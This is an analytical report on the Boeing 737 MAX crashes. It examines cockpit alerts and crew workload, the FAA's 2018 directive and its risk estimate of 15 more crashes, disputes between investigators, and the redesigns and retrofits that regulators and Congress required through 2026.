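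The Ethiopian flight gives a better idea of how much such an alert would have helped. The crew already had a warning light for the vane that failed. Its heater failed at the same time, and the first officer called out the anti-ice warning within seconds. Nobody checked which part had failed until 08:42:47, four minutes later, when the captain asked about it and then read out "Left Alpha Vane" (alpha is the engineers' word for angle of attack). By then the crew had shut off the motor, and the information did not help them. An AOA DISAGREE message on the main screens would have been harder to overlook than a heater light overhead, but the crew would still have had to link a faulty vane to the movement of the tail.

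The optional angle-of-attack dial might have made the Lion Air captain's confusion worse. Each pilot's dial shows the reading from the vane on that pilot's side. At one point on Flight 610, the left vane read 18 degrees and the right one minus 3. The captain's dial would have shown a high but believable angle that seemed to confirm the warning from his shaking control column. To find the error, he would have had to compare his dial with the other pilot's, which the alert does automatically. On the Ethiopian flight, the dial would have shown an angle so implausible that a pilot could have dismissed it at a glance.

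A switch to silence the stick shaker would have left MCAS running, though it might have helped the pilots to think. Flight 610's crew struggled with simple tasks. At 06:21:37 the captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed steps that pilots must memorize, and the first officer did not respond. In the last minute the captain gave the controller the wrong flight number. But nobody can say how much the shaker contributed to these lapses, because the crew were also dealing with false instrument readings, radio calls and a nose that kept dropping. Before using the switch, they would also have had to decide that a stall warning close to the ground was false. The previous evening's crew flew the same aircraft all the way to Jakarta with the column shaking.

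### What the evidence shows about crews under several alarms

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would deal with a false MCAS activation within four seconds. The Ethiopian crew took 38 seconds to reach the cutout switches, the crew from Denpasar reached them only after climbing several thousand feet, and the crew of Flight 610 never did. The NTSB linked the difference between the assumed and actual responses to alarms that came all at once, and called for "more robust tools and methods" to check such assumptions about pilots.

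Three crews are a small sample, but the simulator sessions in December 2018 support the same conclusion. When the investigators recreated Flight 610, including its radio calls, they found it hard to finish the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and each new MCAS command distracted them from it. The aircraft stayed controllable as long as the pilot kept trimming, and the runaway-stabilizer procedure ended the problem. After two full MCAS commands with no opposing trim, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

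The pilots' difficulty with the checklist in the simulator is stronger evidence because they knew that MCAS existed and which fault they were flying. For the same reason, their success with the cutout switches is weak evidence that a crew who didn't know what was wrong would have managed it. The sessions did not test an AOA DISAGREE alert or a dial as a separate condition, so they do not show how much sooner either would have helped a crew identify the fault.

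### The night in Jakarta

The alert could have helped most on the ground. After landing on 28 October, the crew reported the disagreements in airspeed and altitude and the pressure light. They left out the most alarming events, which were the stick shaker activating and their use of the cutout switches. An engineer cleaned an electrical connector, flushed the left-hand air-pressure lines, ran the tests and released the aircraft at 02:30, four hours before it crashed.

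The fault manual led the engineer away from the angle-of-attack sensor. For an airspeed disagreement, it listed six parts to replace or repair in order of likelihood, with that sensor fifth, and it included no step for measuring the vane's angle. The crew had reported the messages they saw, so they would probably have reported AOA DISAGREE too if it had appeared. That report would have pointed to the sensor, which another engineer had replaced earlier the same day. The Indonesian investigators concluded that only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the problem.

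The strongest argument for the alert is that it could have led engineers to check the sensor, which didn't depend on anyone thinking quickly, but this argument isn't conclusive. For an AOA DISAGREE entry, the manual's first step was to look for fault messages stored in the aircraft's computer. The miscalibrated sensor was electrically sound and may not have left any. An engineer who followed the manual exactly could have found nothing and released the aircraft, unless they wondered about the new sensor and measured it.

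An alert could not have revealed the Ethiopian aircraft's vane fault before the accident flight, whether or not a bird strike broke the vane, because the vane worked normally until after takeoff. EAIB lists earlier electrical and flight-control faults on the aircraft and correctly states that a bird strike can explain none of them, but this does not establish what broke the vane. Boeing engineers associate a sudden jump to an extreme angle, followed within seconds by a heater warning, with a bird strike.

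### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's EAIB named a single probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, according to *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, an article on the aviation-safety blog Fear of Landing. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-made, wanted the causes to include the crew's handling of the emergency. According to NTSB (2022), the agency took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because the Ethiopians had left them out of the final report.

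France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, backed the NTSB a week later, according to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). Its main criticism concerned what the crew did before MCAS activated, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Both agencies complained that the Ethiopians had ignored or suppressed information from the recorders, Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. In a further statement, NTSB (2023) objected to several other findings.

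Each side had an interest in the outcome, since the Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry of a government that owns the airline, and the NTSB is an agency of the country that built and certified the aircraft. But the Ethiopian timeline supports much of the foreign criticism. The crew tried to engage the autopilot with a stall warning active, retracted the flaps, left the engines at takeoff power and let the speed climb beyond the limit. The speed probably helps explain why the trim wheel would not turn, and therefore why the crew switched the trim motor, and with it MCAS, back on. Investigators trying to prevent accidents should have asked why two qualified pilots did these things. AviationPros quotes John Lauber, a former NTSB member, as saying that leaving such questions out meant missing safety lessons.

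Aviation Week reported that some of the investigators went further and thought the crew's performance mattered more than the design. That is harder to accept, because the two crews made different mistakes and MCAS was the common factor. The Ethiopian first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience, yet he suggested the cutout switches. The two pilots of Flight 610 had more than 5,000 hours each and did not find that remedy in eleven minutes.

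The dispute therefore matters more for assigning blame than for choosing equipment. If the Ethiopians are right, the aircraft needed a comparison of sensor readings that would stop the false command. The Americans and the French hold that the crew were already overloaded before MCAS acted, in which case an extra message or switch would have been one more thing for them to deal with.

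## Why did the FAA accept a written pilot procedure after the first crash?

The FAA expected nearly every crew to carry out the procedure correctly and Boeing to replace the faulty software within months. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to add the procedure to the 737 MAX's flight manual. Four weeks later, its engineers calculated that the fault would destroy about 15 more aircraft if nobody corrected it. The FAA left the MAX in service, and the second crash happened three months later.

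### What the directive told pilots

The FAA sent *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) directly to owners and operators. It warned that one falsely high angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. If the stabilizer moved on its own and the crew saw any of nine listed signs, they had to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer. The signs included a stick shaker activating on one side, disagreeing airspeeds or altitudes, and an autopilot that disconnected or would not engage.

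The directive required no new parts, software or training. Airlines could comply by changing pages in a manual, which was cheaper and quicker than any other fix.

Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin with the same advice a day earlier. It described the repeated nose-down movement and explained how to stop it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the bulletin at length. Both documents listed the AOA DISAGREE alert only for aircraft with an "option" installed. For most airlines, this was the first hint that their standard alert did not work.

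Neither document mentioned MCAS, because the FAA had removed the name from its draft. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in 2019, later explained that a name missing from the pilots' manuals might have caused confusion in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer rather than troubleshoot MCAS. This was reasonable for a checklist, since the cutout switches work whatever is driving the motor. But it also left out useful information, such as the fact that extending the flaps stops MCAS. The captain of Flight 610 had extended them once, apparently without knowing why it helped.

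Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the list of signs did not point clearly to MCAS. She said pilots would see and feel something different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which would slow their diagnosis. She also objected that the FAA had not required any training.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information, so they went without an official description for only three days. The lack of training probably mattered more. The Ethiopian crew found the cutout switches in 38 seconds, but by then the stabilizer was badly out of place. Reading about the procedure may have helped them choose the right switches, but they would have needed practice to respond much faster.

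### How the FAA calculated the risk

When a fault turns up in aircraft already in service, the FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to judge how serious it is. In outline, the method multiplies four things:

1. the number of hours the affected aircraft will fly
2. how often the fault will occur in each hour
3. the chance that the fault will end in an accident
4. the number of people each accident will kill.

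FAA engineers estimated the MAX's crash risk on 3 December 2018. According to the House Committee, they assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years. They also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false MCAS activation, and that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. They estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That is about one crash every two years. The engineers allowed for the directive but assumed that Boeing would never correct MCAS.

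These figures also imply how often the FAA expected a bad vane to set off MCAS. If one false activation in 100 led to a crash, 15.4 crashes would mean 1,540 false activations. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, as in the earlier examples, the fleet would fly 432 million hours in 30 years, or about 280,000 hours per false activation.

That rate looks realistic in hindsight. On the same assumption about use, the MAX fleet had flown very roughly 900,000 hours by the second crash, enough for about three false activations. Bad vanes had set off MCAS on two aircraft. The error was in the estimate of what crews would do. If only one crew in 100 failed to cope, the expected number of crashes by then was about 0.03, but there had been two.

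### The one crew in 100

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee, said the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). When the FAA made its calculation, two MAX crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had lost its aircraft. If the failure rate had been one in 100, the chance that at least one of the two crews would lose its aircraft was about 2 percent.

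The two flights are weaker evidence than they look. The FAA was studying the fault because an aircraft had crashed, so the sample was bound to include a crash, and neither crew had seen the directive. Still, nothing in the two flights supported a figure as low as one in 100. Research on surprise also suggested that the figure was too low. In a 2016 dissertation cited by the House Committee, Michael Gillen at the University of North Dakota concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. The test pilot's slow response in Boeing's 2012 simulator runs was further evidence, but the FAA apparently didn't know about it.

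The result is very sensitive to the assumed share of crews that fail. The table changes only that share and keeps the FAA's other inputs. Its last column covers the seven months from the calculation to July 2019, when the FAA expected the new software. Over that period, an average fleet of about 400 aircraft would have flown about 700,000 hours and had about 2.5 false activations.

| Crews that fail to respond | Crashes in 30 years | Deaths in 30 years | Crashes expected by July 2019 |
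|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | About 290 | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's figure) | 15.4 | 2,921 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | About 29,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | About 146,000 | 1.2 |

With the FAA's figure for crew failures, the chance of another crash before the fix was about one in 40. If one crew in ten failed, the chance was between one in five and one in four. If half of crews failed, another crash was more likely than not.

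### Was the risk acceptable until the fix?

The FAA's guidance value for a fault left uncorrected was 0.02 accidents over the remaining life of the fleet. The estimate of 15.4 accidents was 770 times higher, so the agency had to order a correction. Boeing's safety review board had decided on 15 November that the fault was a safety issue, because the board estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome at more than one in a billion per flight.

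The FAA decided separately whether the MAX could keep flying until airlines had the new software. FAA staff wrote on the form for their review board that the risk to the fleet was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" during that time. By the rough calculation above, 0.025 crashes were expected in seven months. That is more than the 0.02 that the guidance allows for the whole remaining life of a fleet, although 0.02 is not a limit on such a temporary period. The FAA's estimate also works out to one crash in 28 million flight hours, about 36 times the rate that the certification rules allow for a catastrophic failure.

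Regulators have to accept some extra risk while a fault is being fixed, or every serious fault would ground a fleet. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by the scientific bodies that advise the US government, notes that only an aircraft out of service is absolutely safe. But the case for accepting the risk depended on the fix arriving soon. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that it might take about six weeks. By the end of the year the FAA was planning around a date in July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the old software between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

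### The FAA's defence and the objections

Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House Committee that the directive was only an interim measure and that the redesign of MCAS had started immediately after the first crash. He thought the agency had used the risk method correctly. He also defended relying on crews, whom he regarded as part of the system, with their own tasks. Committee staff asked whether he was troubled by what the FAA had learned after the crash, including the single sensor and the missing risk assessment for the more powerful MCAS. He said he was not, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene.

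The FAA's directive relied on pilots to respond correctly to the fault. Boeing had also relied on this during certification, and the Lion Air crash had just given the FAA a reason to doubt it. The directive was a sensible response in the week after the accident, but the FAA was wrong to keep relying on pilots without testing whether the new instructions had made them a reliable safeguard. It could have tried the procedure in a simulator with ordinary airline crews who did not know which fault was coming.

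In another defence, at a hearing in December 2019, Dickson said the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. The written answers are consistent with the directive, which describes the fault accurately. Investigators still had much to learn about the sensor's repair and the crew's actions, but the FAA did not need that information to see that one bad vane could endanger the aircraft.

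The FAA issued its directive after Flight 610 crashed and finished its risk analysis later, FlightGlobal reported. The analysis projected at least 15 more crashes if MCAS stayed unchanged for 30 years, which the agency did not plan to allow. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, reversed this order in his statement to the Senate (Stumo, 2020, *Statement of Michael Stumo*). He said the FAA projected the crashes and then issued a directive when it should have made Boeing fix the problem, and that there was "no excuse" for inaction after Flight 610. His underlying objection is harder to answer, because the FAA had worked out what the fault could do and still let the aircraft carry passengers.

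The agency also received new reasons for doubt but, in the House Committee's view, did not take them into account. On 17 December 2018 Boeing gave it a presentation on MCAS's development. Boeing acknowledged that it had identified false data from a single vane but had not analysed it in its assessment of single and multiple failures. Boeing had finished that assessment before making MCAS more powerful and had not repeated it. It maintained that none of this broke the rules.

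Pilot training also remained minimal. On 30 January 2019 Boeing proposed only Level A training on the revised MCAS. Level A is the lowest level, meant for changes that would not harm safety even if a pilot forgot about them. Boeing argued that the differences MCAS made between the 737 NG and the MAX did not affect flight safety. On 1 March an FAA official agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that it might not qualify. The FAA scheduled the simulator tests for 13 March, but the second crash happened on 10 March.

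### Who saw the analysis

A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office received the engineers' estimate on 11 December 2018. It is unclear how widely it was shared beyond the board. Bahrami said a year later that he knew the method but not the details of the MAX analysis. The FAA refused to tell DeFazio which of its senior officials had known about the estimate, and withheld its internal messages about it. On 14 February 2019 Bahrami briefed DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, and the FAA described the Lion Air accident as a "one-off". The House Committee made the estimate public on 11 December 2019.

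The secrecy kept pilots' unions and airlines from questioning whether 99 crews in 100 would cope, though they were in a good position to do so. If they had known, some airlines might have arranged simulator practice without an order from the FAA.

The FAA kept to its position even after the second crash. On 12 March 2019 its acting head said the data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", although China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had already acted. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami how closely the flight paths of the two aircraft matched. It also reported that investigators had found a flap mechanism in the retracted position, which meant MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the MAX that day.

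### Reform of the method

Section 130 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, required the FAA to commission a National Academies review of the method within 15 days. The reviewers made 13 recommendations in 2022, to be carried out within 6 to 18 months, according to FLYING. They found gaps in how the FAA modelled risks and allowed for uncertainty in its decisions. The Columbian reported that the reviewers also criticized the use of subjective judgments in place of data, and that the FAA had declined to discuss the MAX assessment with them.

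The FAA put some of the changes into *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), its order telling staff how to handle faults in service. The FAA must now send Congress its risk assessments after certain fatal airliner accidents. A later amendment to the order changed the membership of the review boards and added instructions on uncertainty in risk calculations. The agency has also drafted a new edition of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*.

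Notifying Congress could have exposed the 2018 estimate months earlier, if an accident to a foreign airline counted. Allowing for uncertainty would have addressed the problem more directly. If the FAA's engineers had shown their board the results for one crew in ten failing to respond correctly, beside those for one in 100, the board would have seen that its decision depended almost entirely on how often crews would fail. It would still have needed evidence to choose between the two figures, and in December 2018 the best source was a simulator.

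## What did regulators require after the crashes, and why did they disagree?

The American, European and Canadian regulators all required the same fix to MCAS before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. They disagreed about how the rest of the aircraft should handle a faulty angle-of-attack vane, particularly whether two vanes were enough and whether pilots should be able to silence a false stick shaker. In November 2020 the FAA declined to require more on either point, but Europe and Canada pressed Boeing for further changes. In December 2022 Congress required most of the changes they had secured, but exempted Boeing from a larger change to the 737's cockpit alerts.

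### What the FAA ordered in November 2020

The FAA directive that ended the twenty-month grounding replaced the written procedure of 2018. Its main requirement was new software for the flight control computers.

| Requirement | What it does | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both vanes | Disables MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One bad vane could set off MCAS |
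| One activation per event | Lets MCAS act again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the trigger point and risen again | MCAS started afresh each time the pilots trimmed |
| Limited movement | Keeps the stabilizer within the range that pilots can counter with the column alone | Repeated commands added up until the column could not raise the nose |
| Checks between the two computers | Blocks a wrong stabilizer command from either computer | A computer fault could have moved the stabilizer with both vanes healthy |
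| Working AOA DISAGREE alert | Appears on both pilots' main screens when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds | The alert worked only on aircraft with the optional dial |
| Rerouted wiring | Separates the wires that control the stabilizer motor | A short circuit could have run the motor |

Some commenters on the draft worried about the two limits for disagreement between the vanes. If the vanes differ by 8 degrees, for example, the software disables MCAS but the AOA DISAGREE alert stays off. The FAA explained that an aircraft flying slowly with its flaps out tends to slip sideways more, so working vanes read further apart. The alert operates throughout the flight, so it needs the looser limit. MCAS runs only with the flaps up, at higher speeds, where a tighter limit is possible.

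Pilots still learn of the shutdown from the SPEED TRIM FAIL light, and a light stays on after landing. The airline may not fly the aircraft again until mechanics have repaired the fault. That rule would have grounded the Lion Air aircraft in Jakarta, no matter how little its crew reported.

The directive also required airlines to test the calibration of every vane once before the MAX returned to service. Collins, which makes the sensor, added a final check to its workshop manual. The check uses separate equipment, so it can reveal a mistake in setting up the main calibration instrument. Such a mistake is probably why the Lion Air vane read 21 degrees too high.

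The FAA considered the missing AOA DISAGREE alert a breach of the approved design but not an unsafe condition in itself. It required the alert because the new checklists relied on it. Boeing asked the FAA to say that the checklists merely "reference" the alert, since pilots might also recognise the problem from disagreeing airspeeds. The FAA agreed with this reasoning.

Boeing also objected to a sentence about how quickly pilots must act. It wanted the FAA to note that every emergency calls for a timely response, but the FAA kept its wording. The FAA explained that at the time of the crashes, safe flight after a false MCAS command had depended on pilots acting within a fairly short time, either by using the cutout switches or by trimming with long presses of the thumb switches instead of several short ones. With the new software, pilots can counter such a command with the control column alone.

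The directive did not cover training, which came under different rules. The FAA required it separately, after tests in September 2020 with the regulators of Canada, Brazil and the European Union. Airline pilots of varied experience used the new checklists in these tests, and the regulators concluded that every airline pilot on the MAX needed training in a full flight simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. The course includes trimming by hand, watching MCAS act at a high angle of attack and flying with unreliable airspeed.

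### Two vanes or three?

The FAA received about 230 comments on its draft directive, thirty of them about the number of vanes. The British pilots' union and the families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight were among those who wanted at least three sources, so that the computers could identify a faulty one by comparing it with the others and ignore it.

The FAA replied that a function must keep working after any single failure only if the aircraft cannot fly and land safely without it. Other functions may simply shut down. The FAA had flown the MAX with MCAS switched off and found it stable and controllable, as did EASA in its own flight tests. The rules therefore do not require a third vane, which would have kept MCAS running if the aircraft approached a stall on the same flight as a vane failure.

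This is convincing as an answer about MCAS, and a designer who wanted a third vane only to feed MCAS would have struggled to justify it. But a bad vane also distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side and shakes the control column, and shutting down MCAS fixes neither problem. Turkey's aviation authority and Ethiopian Airlines suggested that, without a new vane, the aircraft's computers could reject a vane's data if its heater failed as the reading jumped, if the reading made no sense for the conditions, or if it disagreed with an estimate calculated from other data. The FAA replied that its regulations did not require this and that the 737's air-data system could not do it. Pilots had a warning for a failed heater and a checklist for finding the instruments they could trust.

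EASA began with the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack vane. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes how each generation of the 737 depended more on angle-of-attack data than the last, although the aircraft still sent each vane's signal to separate computers, as in the original architecture. The design therefore relied heavily on the crew to sort out the effects of one failed vane. AVweb's *Canada, Europe Add MAX Fixes* reported that EASA wanted redundancy equivalent to a third vane, and wanted systems besides MCAS to check the two vanes against each other.

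EASA asked Boeing to consider fitting a third vane. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing studied the idea and decided against it because, with the 737's separate computers, it "would require a significant engineering effort". Each computer was designed to use the vane on its own side, so a third signal would presumably have needed new wiring and a new way of sharing data. This is a cost argument, though without a figure. Boeing instead offered software, to be ready within two years, that would detect most vane failures and keep their effects out of the cockpit. It also offered a switch for choosing which air data to use.

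EASA accepted the offer. It acknowledged there was "no formal requirement" for a third vane and judged the new design more robust than the existing one, even though some speed trim function might be lost after a failure. Boeing agreed to build the software into the 737-10 from the start of production and to retrofit it to the MAXs already flying.

The two agencies agreed on what the rules demanded and that the repaired MAX was safe, but they handled further improvements differently. EASA described its extra items as improvements that did not concern an unsafe condition. AVweb's *EASA Ready To Approve MAX Return To Service* reported that the agency called the aircraft safe while recommending a third sensor. The FAA was writing an airworthiness directive, which corrects a specific unsafe condition, and it treated requests beyond that condition as outside its scope. EASA bargained with Boeing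 over further improvements, and it had leverage because Boeing still needed its approval of the 737-10. EASA's director said that Boeing had made the commitment "at our insistence", according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

EASA also had reasons to trust Boeing's analyses less. When Europe first approved the MAX, Boeing had not adequately presented MCAS as new or critical. When EASA pilots later flew a set of failures in Boeing's engineering simulator, some of the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also found that Boeing had not justified its assumption that pilots would notice an autopilot fault near the ground within half a second. It doubled this to one second, which raised the height below which European crews may not use the autopilot. Boeing had also not run suitable tests of what a failed sensor would do during certain high-precision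 approaches. EASA ran its own tests in a simulator and banned the MAX from flying those approaches because the results did not fully meet its regulatory objective. It concluded that the weaknesses behind MCAS were "not an isolated case".

The FAA's case for two vanes depended on pilots handling the remaining effects of a failure with a checklist. The agency had tested this with crews of varying experience, which is much better evidence than Boeing had in 2017. But EASA had found Boeing making unsupported assumptions about pilots in systems unrelated to MCAS, so reducing what pilots had to handle was a sensible precaution against other assumptions that nobody had found.

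### Silencing a false stick shaker

Transport Canada's main objection was to the stick shaker. It wanted pilots to be able to turn the device off when a faulty vane had clearly triggered it, because it adds distraction and stress to an emergency. According to Canadian Aviator's *TC Wants MAX Stick Shaker Shutoff*, the regulator wanted the flight manual to explain how to pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker, a small safety switch that cuts the power to one device. This would serve until Boeing developed and retrofitted a proper override.

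American and British pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines and the aviation authority of the United Arab Emirates raised the same concern with the FAA, and several of them asked for a circuit-breaker procedure. The FAA evaluated one and rejected it because some pilots could not easily reach the breakers from their normal seating position, the extra steps would lengthen an already long checklist, and a pilot who pulled the wrong breaker could create a new hazard. The FAA also argued that the shaker did not affect control of the aircraft, and that the new software had removed the largest source of workload, MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down. AVweb's *Stick Shaker Disagreement Threatens MAX Consensus* reported a further worry that letting pilots switch off a stall warning would set a dangerous precedent.

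Europe sided with Canada, and EASA had the checklist for unreliable airspeed rewritten to include the option of pulling the breaker. A crew with a failed vane ends up using that checklist, and in EASA's simulator sessions the original version gave pilots too much to do. These sessions do not directly contradict the FAA's tests, because EASA was judging the original checklist and the FAA was judging the whole redesigned aircraft. Both agencies still had to decide how much distraction was too much, and no rule sets a numerical limit.

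Canada made the procedure optional and let the captain decide whether to disable a "loud and intrusive" warning (Transport Canada, 2020). It required coloured caps on the correct breakers to reduce the risk of pulling the wrong one (Government of Canada, 2021), but the caps did not make the breakers easier to reach. From early 2021, Canadian and American captains therefore had different options for the same fault on the same model.

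The FAA's practical objections to a circuit breaker were good, but they were much weaker against a switch within easy reach, which is what Canada ultimately wanted. The worry about precedent is harder to defend, because the FAA's own crew-alerting rule had required since 2010 that pilots be able to suppress a false alert that interferes with flying. The MAX lacked such a switch only because the FAA had exempted it from that requirement.

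### The old alerting system and two acts of Congress

The families of the Ethiopian victims also asked the FAA to simplify the MAX's alerts. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a union that also represents FAA certification engineers, wanted at least the cockpit changes in the directive to fully meet the current alerting rule. Another commenter wanted Boeing to install the modern EICAS display.

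The FAA answered that the MAX met the rule to the extent its approval required. The alerting system was essentially the same as the 737 NG's, which had proved reliable in service, and the agency said it lacked a "factual basis" for requiring more. It believed that the unsafe condition concerned MCAS and the workload it created, and that the new software dealt with both.

The directive defines the unsafe condition as repeated nose-down commands "in combination with multiple flight deck effects", meaning the shaking control column and the conflicting instruments. The FAA removed the commands but left most of those effects in place, to be managed with better checklists and training. Its tests then showed that crews could manage them. That result supports the decision to let the MAX fly, but it does not settle whether better alerts would have been worth having, which the directive was never designed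 to determine.

EASA had more concerns about the 737's alerting system. Its simulator sessions and evaluation with airline crews exposed several weaknesses, though the long record of the 737 NG did not suggest an unsafe condition. It required new standard procedures for dealing with alerts and got Boeing to agree to a full human-factors study within a year of the MAX's return. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the system "needs to improve", but wanted to make changes step by step to avoid creating new risks, FlightGlobal reported.

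Congress was less patient and gave manufacturers two years in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The Act barred the FAA from approving any airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. The MAX versions already in service were unaffected, but the 737-7 and 737-10 were still awaiting approval, and during 2022 it became clear that Boeing would miss the deadline for both. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between differently equipped 737s could make mistakes.

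In late December 2022 Congress relented and narrowed the ban through a provision in a large government funding bill. The ban now applies only where the manufacturer sought approval on or after 27 December 2020, as the FAA explained in its plan for carrying out the law. Boeing had applied for both versions earlier, so both are exempt. In exchange, every MAX must eventually have, at Boeing's expense, what the law calls a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents of these. Broderick's *Congress Clears 737-7, 737-10 For Approval, Adopts EASA-Backed Fleet Retrofits* describes the provision as an agreement that let Boeing keep the existing flight deck.

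The law required little that Boeing had not already conceded. Boeing had promised EASA the angle-of-attack system almost two years earlier, with a retrofit for the whole fleet, and Canada had told it to provide the switch. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* noted that many had seen the upgrades as inevitable. Congress made them legally binding, set a deadline, and ensured that airlines would not have to pay, which gives airlines less reason to delay the work.

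Several of the changes that the FAA turned down in 2020 thus became law two years later.

| Request to the FAA in 2020 | FAA's answer | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a vane's data when its behaviour shows that it has failed | Regulations do not require it | Boeing agreed to it with EASA; compulsory under the 2022 law |
| A way to silence a false stick shaker | The aircraft is safe without it, and the breakers are hard to reach | Canada and EASA allowed use of the breaker in 2021; a switch is compulsory under the 2022 law |
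| A way to silence a false overspeed warning | Unrelated to the unsafe condition | Compulsory under the 2022 law |
| A third vane | MCAS can safely shut down after one failure | Boeing declined to fit one |
| A modern alerting display | No factual basis for ordering it | Congress exempted the 737-7 and 737-10 |

The FAA refused to mandate these things, and it was right that its rules did not require them. A directive leaves little room for equipment that is useful but not strictly necessary, so somebody else had to insist on it.

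The exemption also had a safety drawback. A modern alerting system would help with unforeseen faults, whereas the equipment Congress chose deals with faulty vanes and two particular false warnings. Boeing's argument about mixed fleets is a reasonable objection to a wholesale change of display, and Ky's caution shows that an independent regulator also took the risk of change seriously. But the retrofit gives pilots a new message, a new switch and a shorter checklist, so Boeing evidently thinks they can cope with some differences between a MAX and an older 737.

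### What the enhanced angle-of-attack system adds

Unlike the revised MCAS software, the enhanced system can identify which vane is wrong, because its five software monitors check each vane separately. Boeing has described three of the monitors, which cover takeoff, the climb that follows and bird strikes.

Both accident faults look easy for monitors of this kind to detect. The Lion Air vane consistently read about 21 degrees too high, so it would not have settled near zero after takeoff, as a working vane does. The Ethiopian vane jumped to 74.5 degrees and its heater failed within seconds, which closely matches Boeing's description of a bird strike. The monitors should have rejected either vane well before MCAS first moved the stabilizer, more than a minute after liftoff.

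Rejecting the faulty vane's data helps more than disabling MCAS. The system blocks the data or replaces it with a default value, which keeps it from corrupting the airspeed and altitude on that side or reaching other systems. On the Ethiopian flight, this should have prevented the autopilot from lowering the nose, which it did before MCAS acted.

The AOA FAIL message shows pilots which vane has failed, left or right. Boeing says that crews with a vane problem must currently work through an extensive checklist. The Ethiopian crew took four minutes to find out that the left vane was at fault, which was too late. The message would have shown them this early on.

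If a bad reading gets past the monitors, the pilots can stop the stick shaker with a dedicated physical switch. This meets the FAA's main objections of 2020, because pilots no longer have to find the right circuit breaker and the switch can be placed within reach.

The aircraft still has two vanes. The "synthetic" source in the law, which Aviation Week described as a "third angle-of-attack data source", is a calculation from measurements the aircraft already makes. It can expose a vane that behaves oddly, but a vane stuck at a believable angle would be harder to detect than one that jumped to 74 degrees.

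Boeing's claim that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in its flight records depends on how its engineers found those failures. Large errors, which caused both crashes, leave an obvious trace in the records, so the claim is strong evidence that the monitors would catch them. It is weaker evidence about small errors, such as a vane reading three degrees high for a week. These might not leave an obvious trace, and if the engineers searched for the same odd behaviour that the monitors detect, they would have missed the same failures as the monitors.

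Several outside checks have covered the system, but they don't test the claim about the records. EASA examined Boeing's proposal in 2021 and found the design sound. The FAA had to evaluate the finished system before it could approve the 737-10, and Boeing included it in a flight-test programme of 976 flights, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). Boeing's pilots simulated vane failures in the air, and its deputy chief pilot for the 737 said the monitors responded correctly each time. Transport Canada has since flown its own tests of the aircraft. Such tests can show that the monitors work on the failures that testers think of. To check the claim about past failures, someone outside Boeing would have to run the monitors on the same flight records and search those records independently for faulty vanes.

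### Where the approvals and retrofits stood in December 2026

The FAA approved the 737-7 on 3 August 2026, almost a decade into its review. The agency said it had required updates to the flight control software and the crew-alerting system, along with a redesigned engine anti-ice system. It approved the 737-10 on 20 October. Ryan reported that the 737-10 is the first airliner to pass under the full requirements of the 2020 act, including its stricter safety assessments and human-factors evaluations. Boeing had 1,555 orders for the 737-10, more than 30 percent of its outstanding MAX orders.

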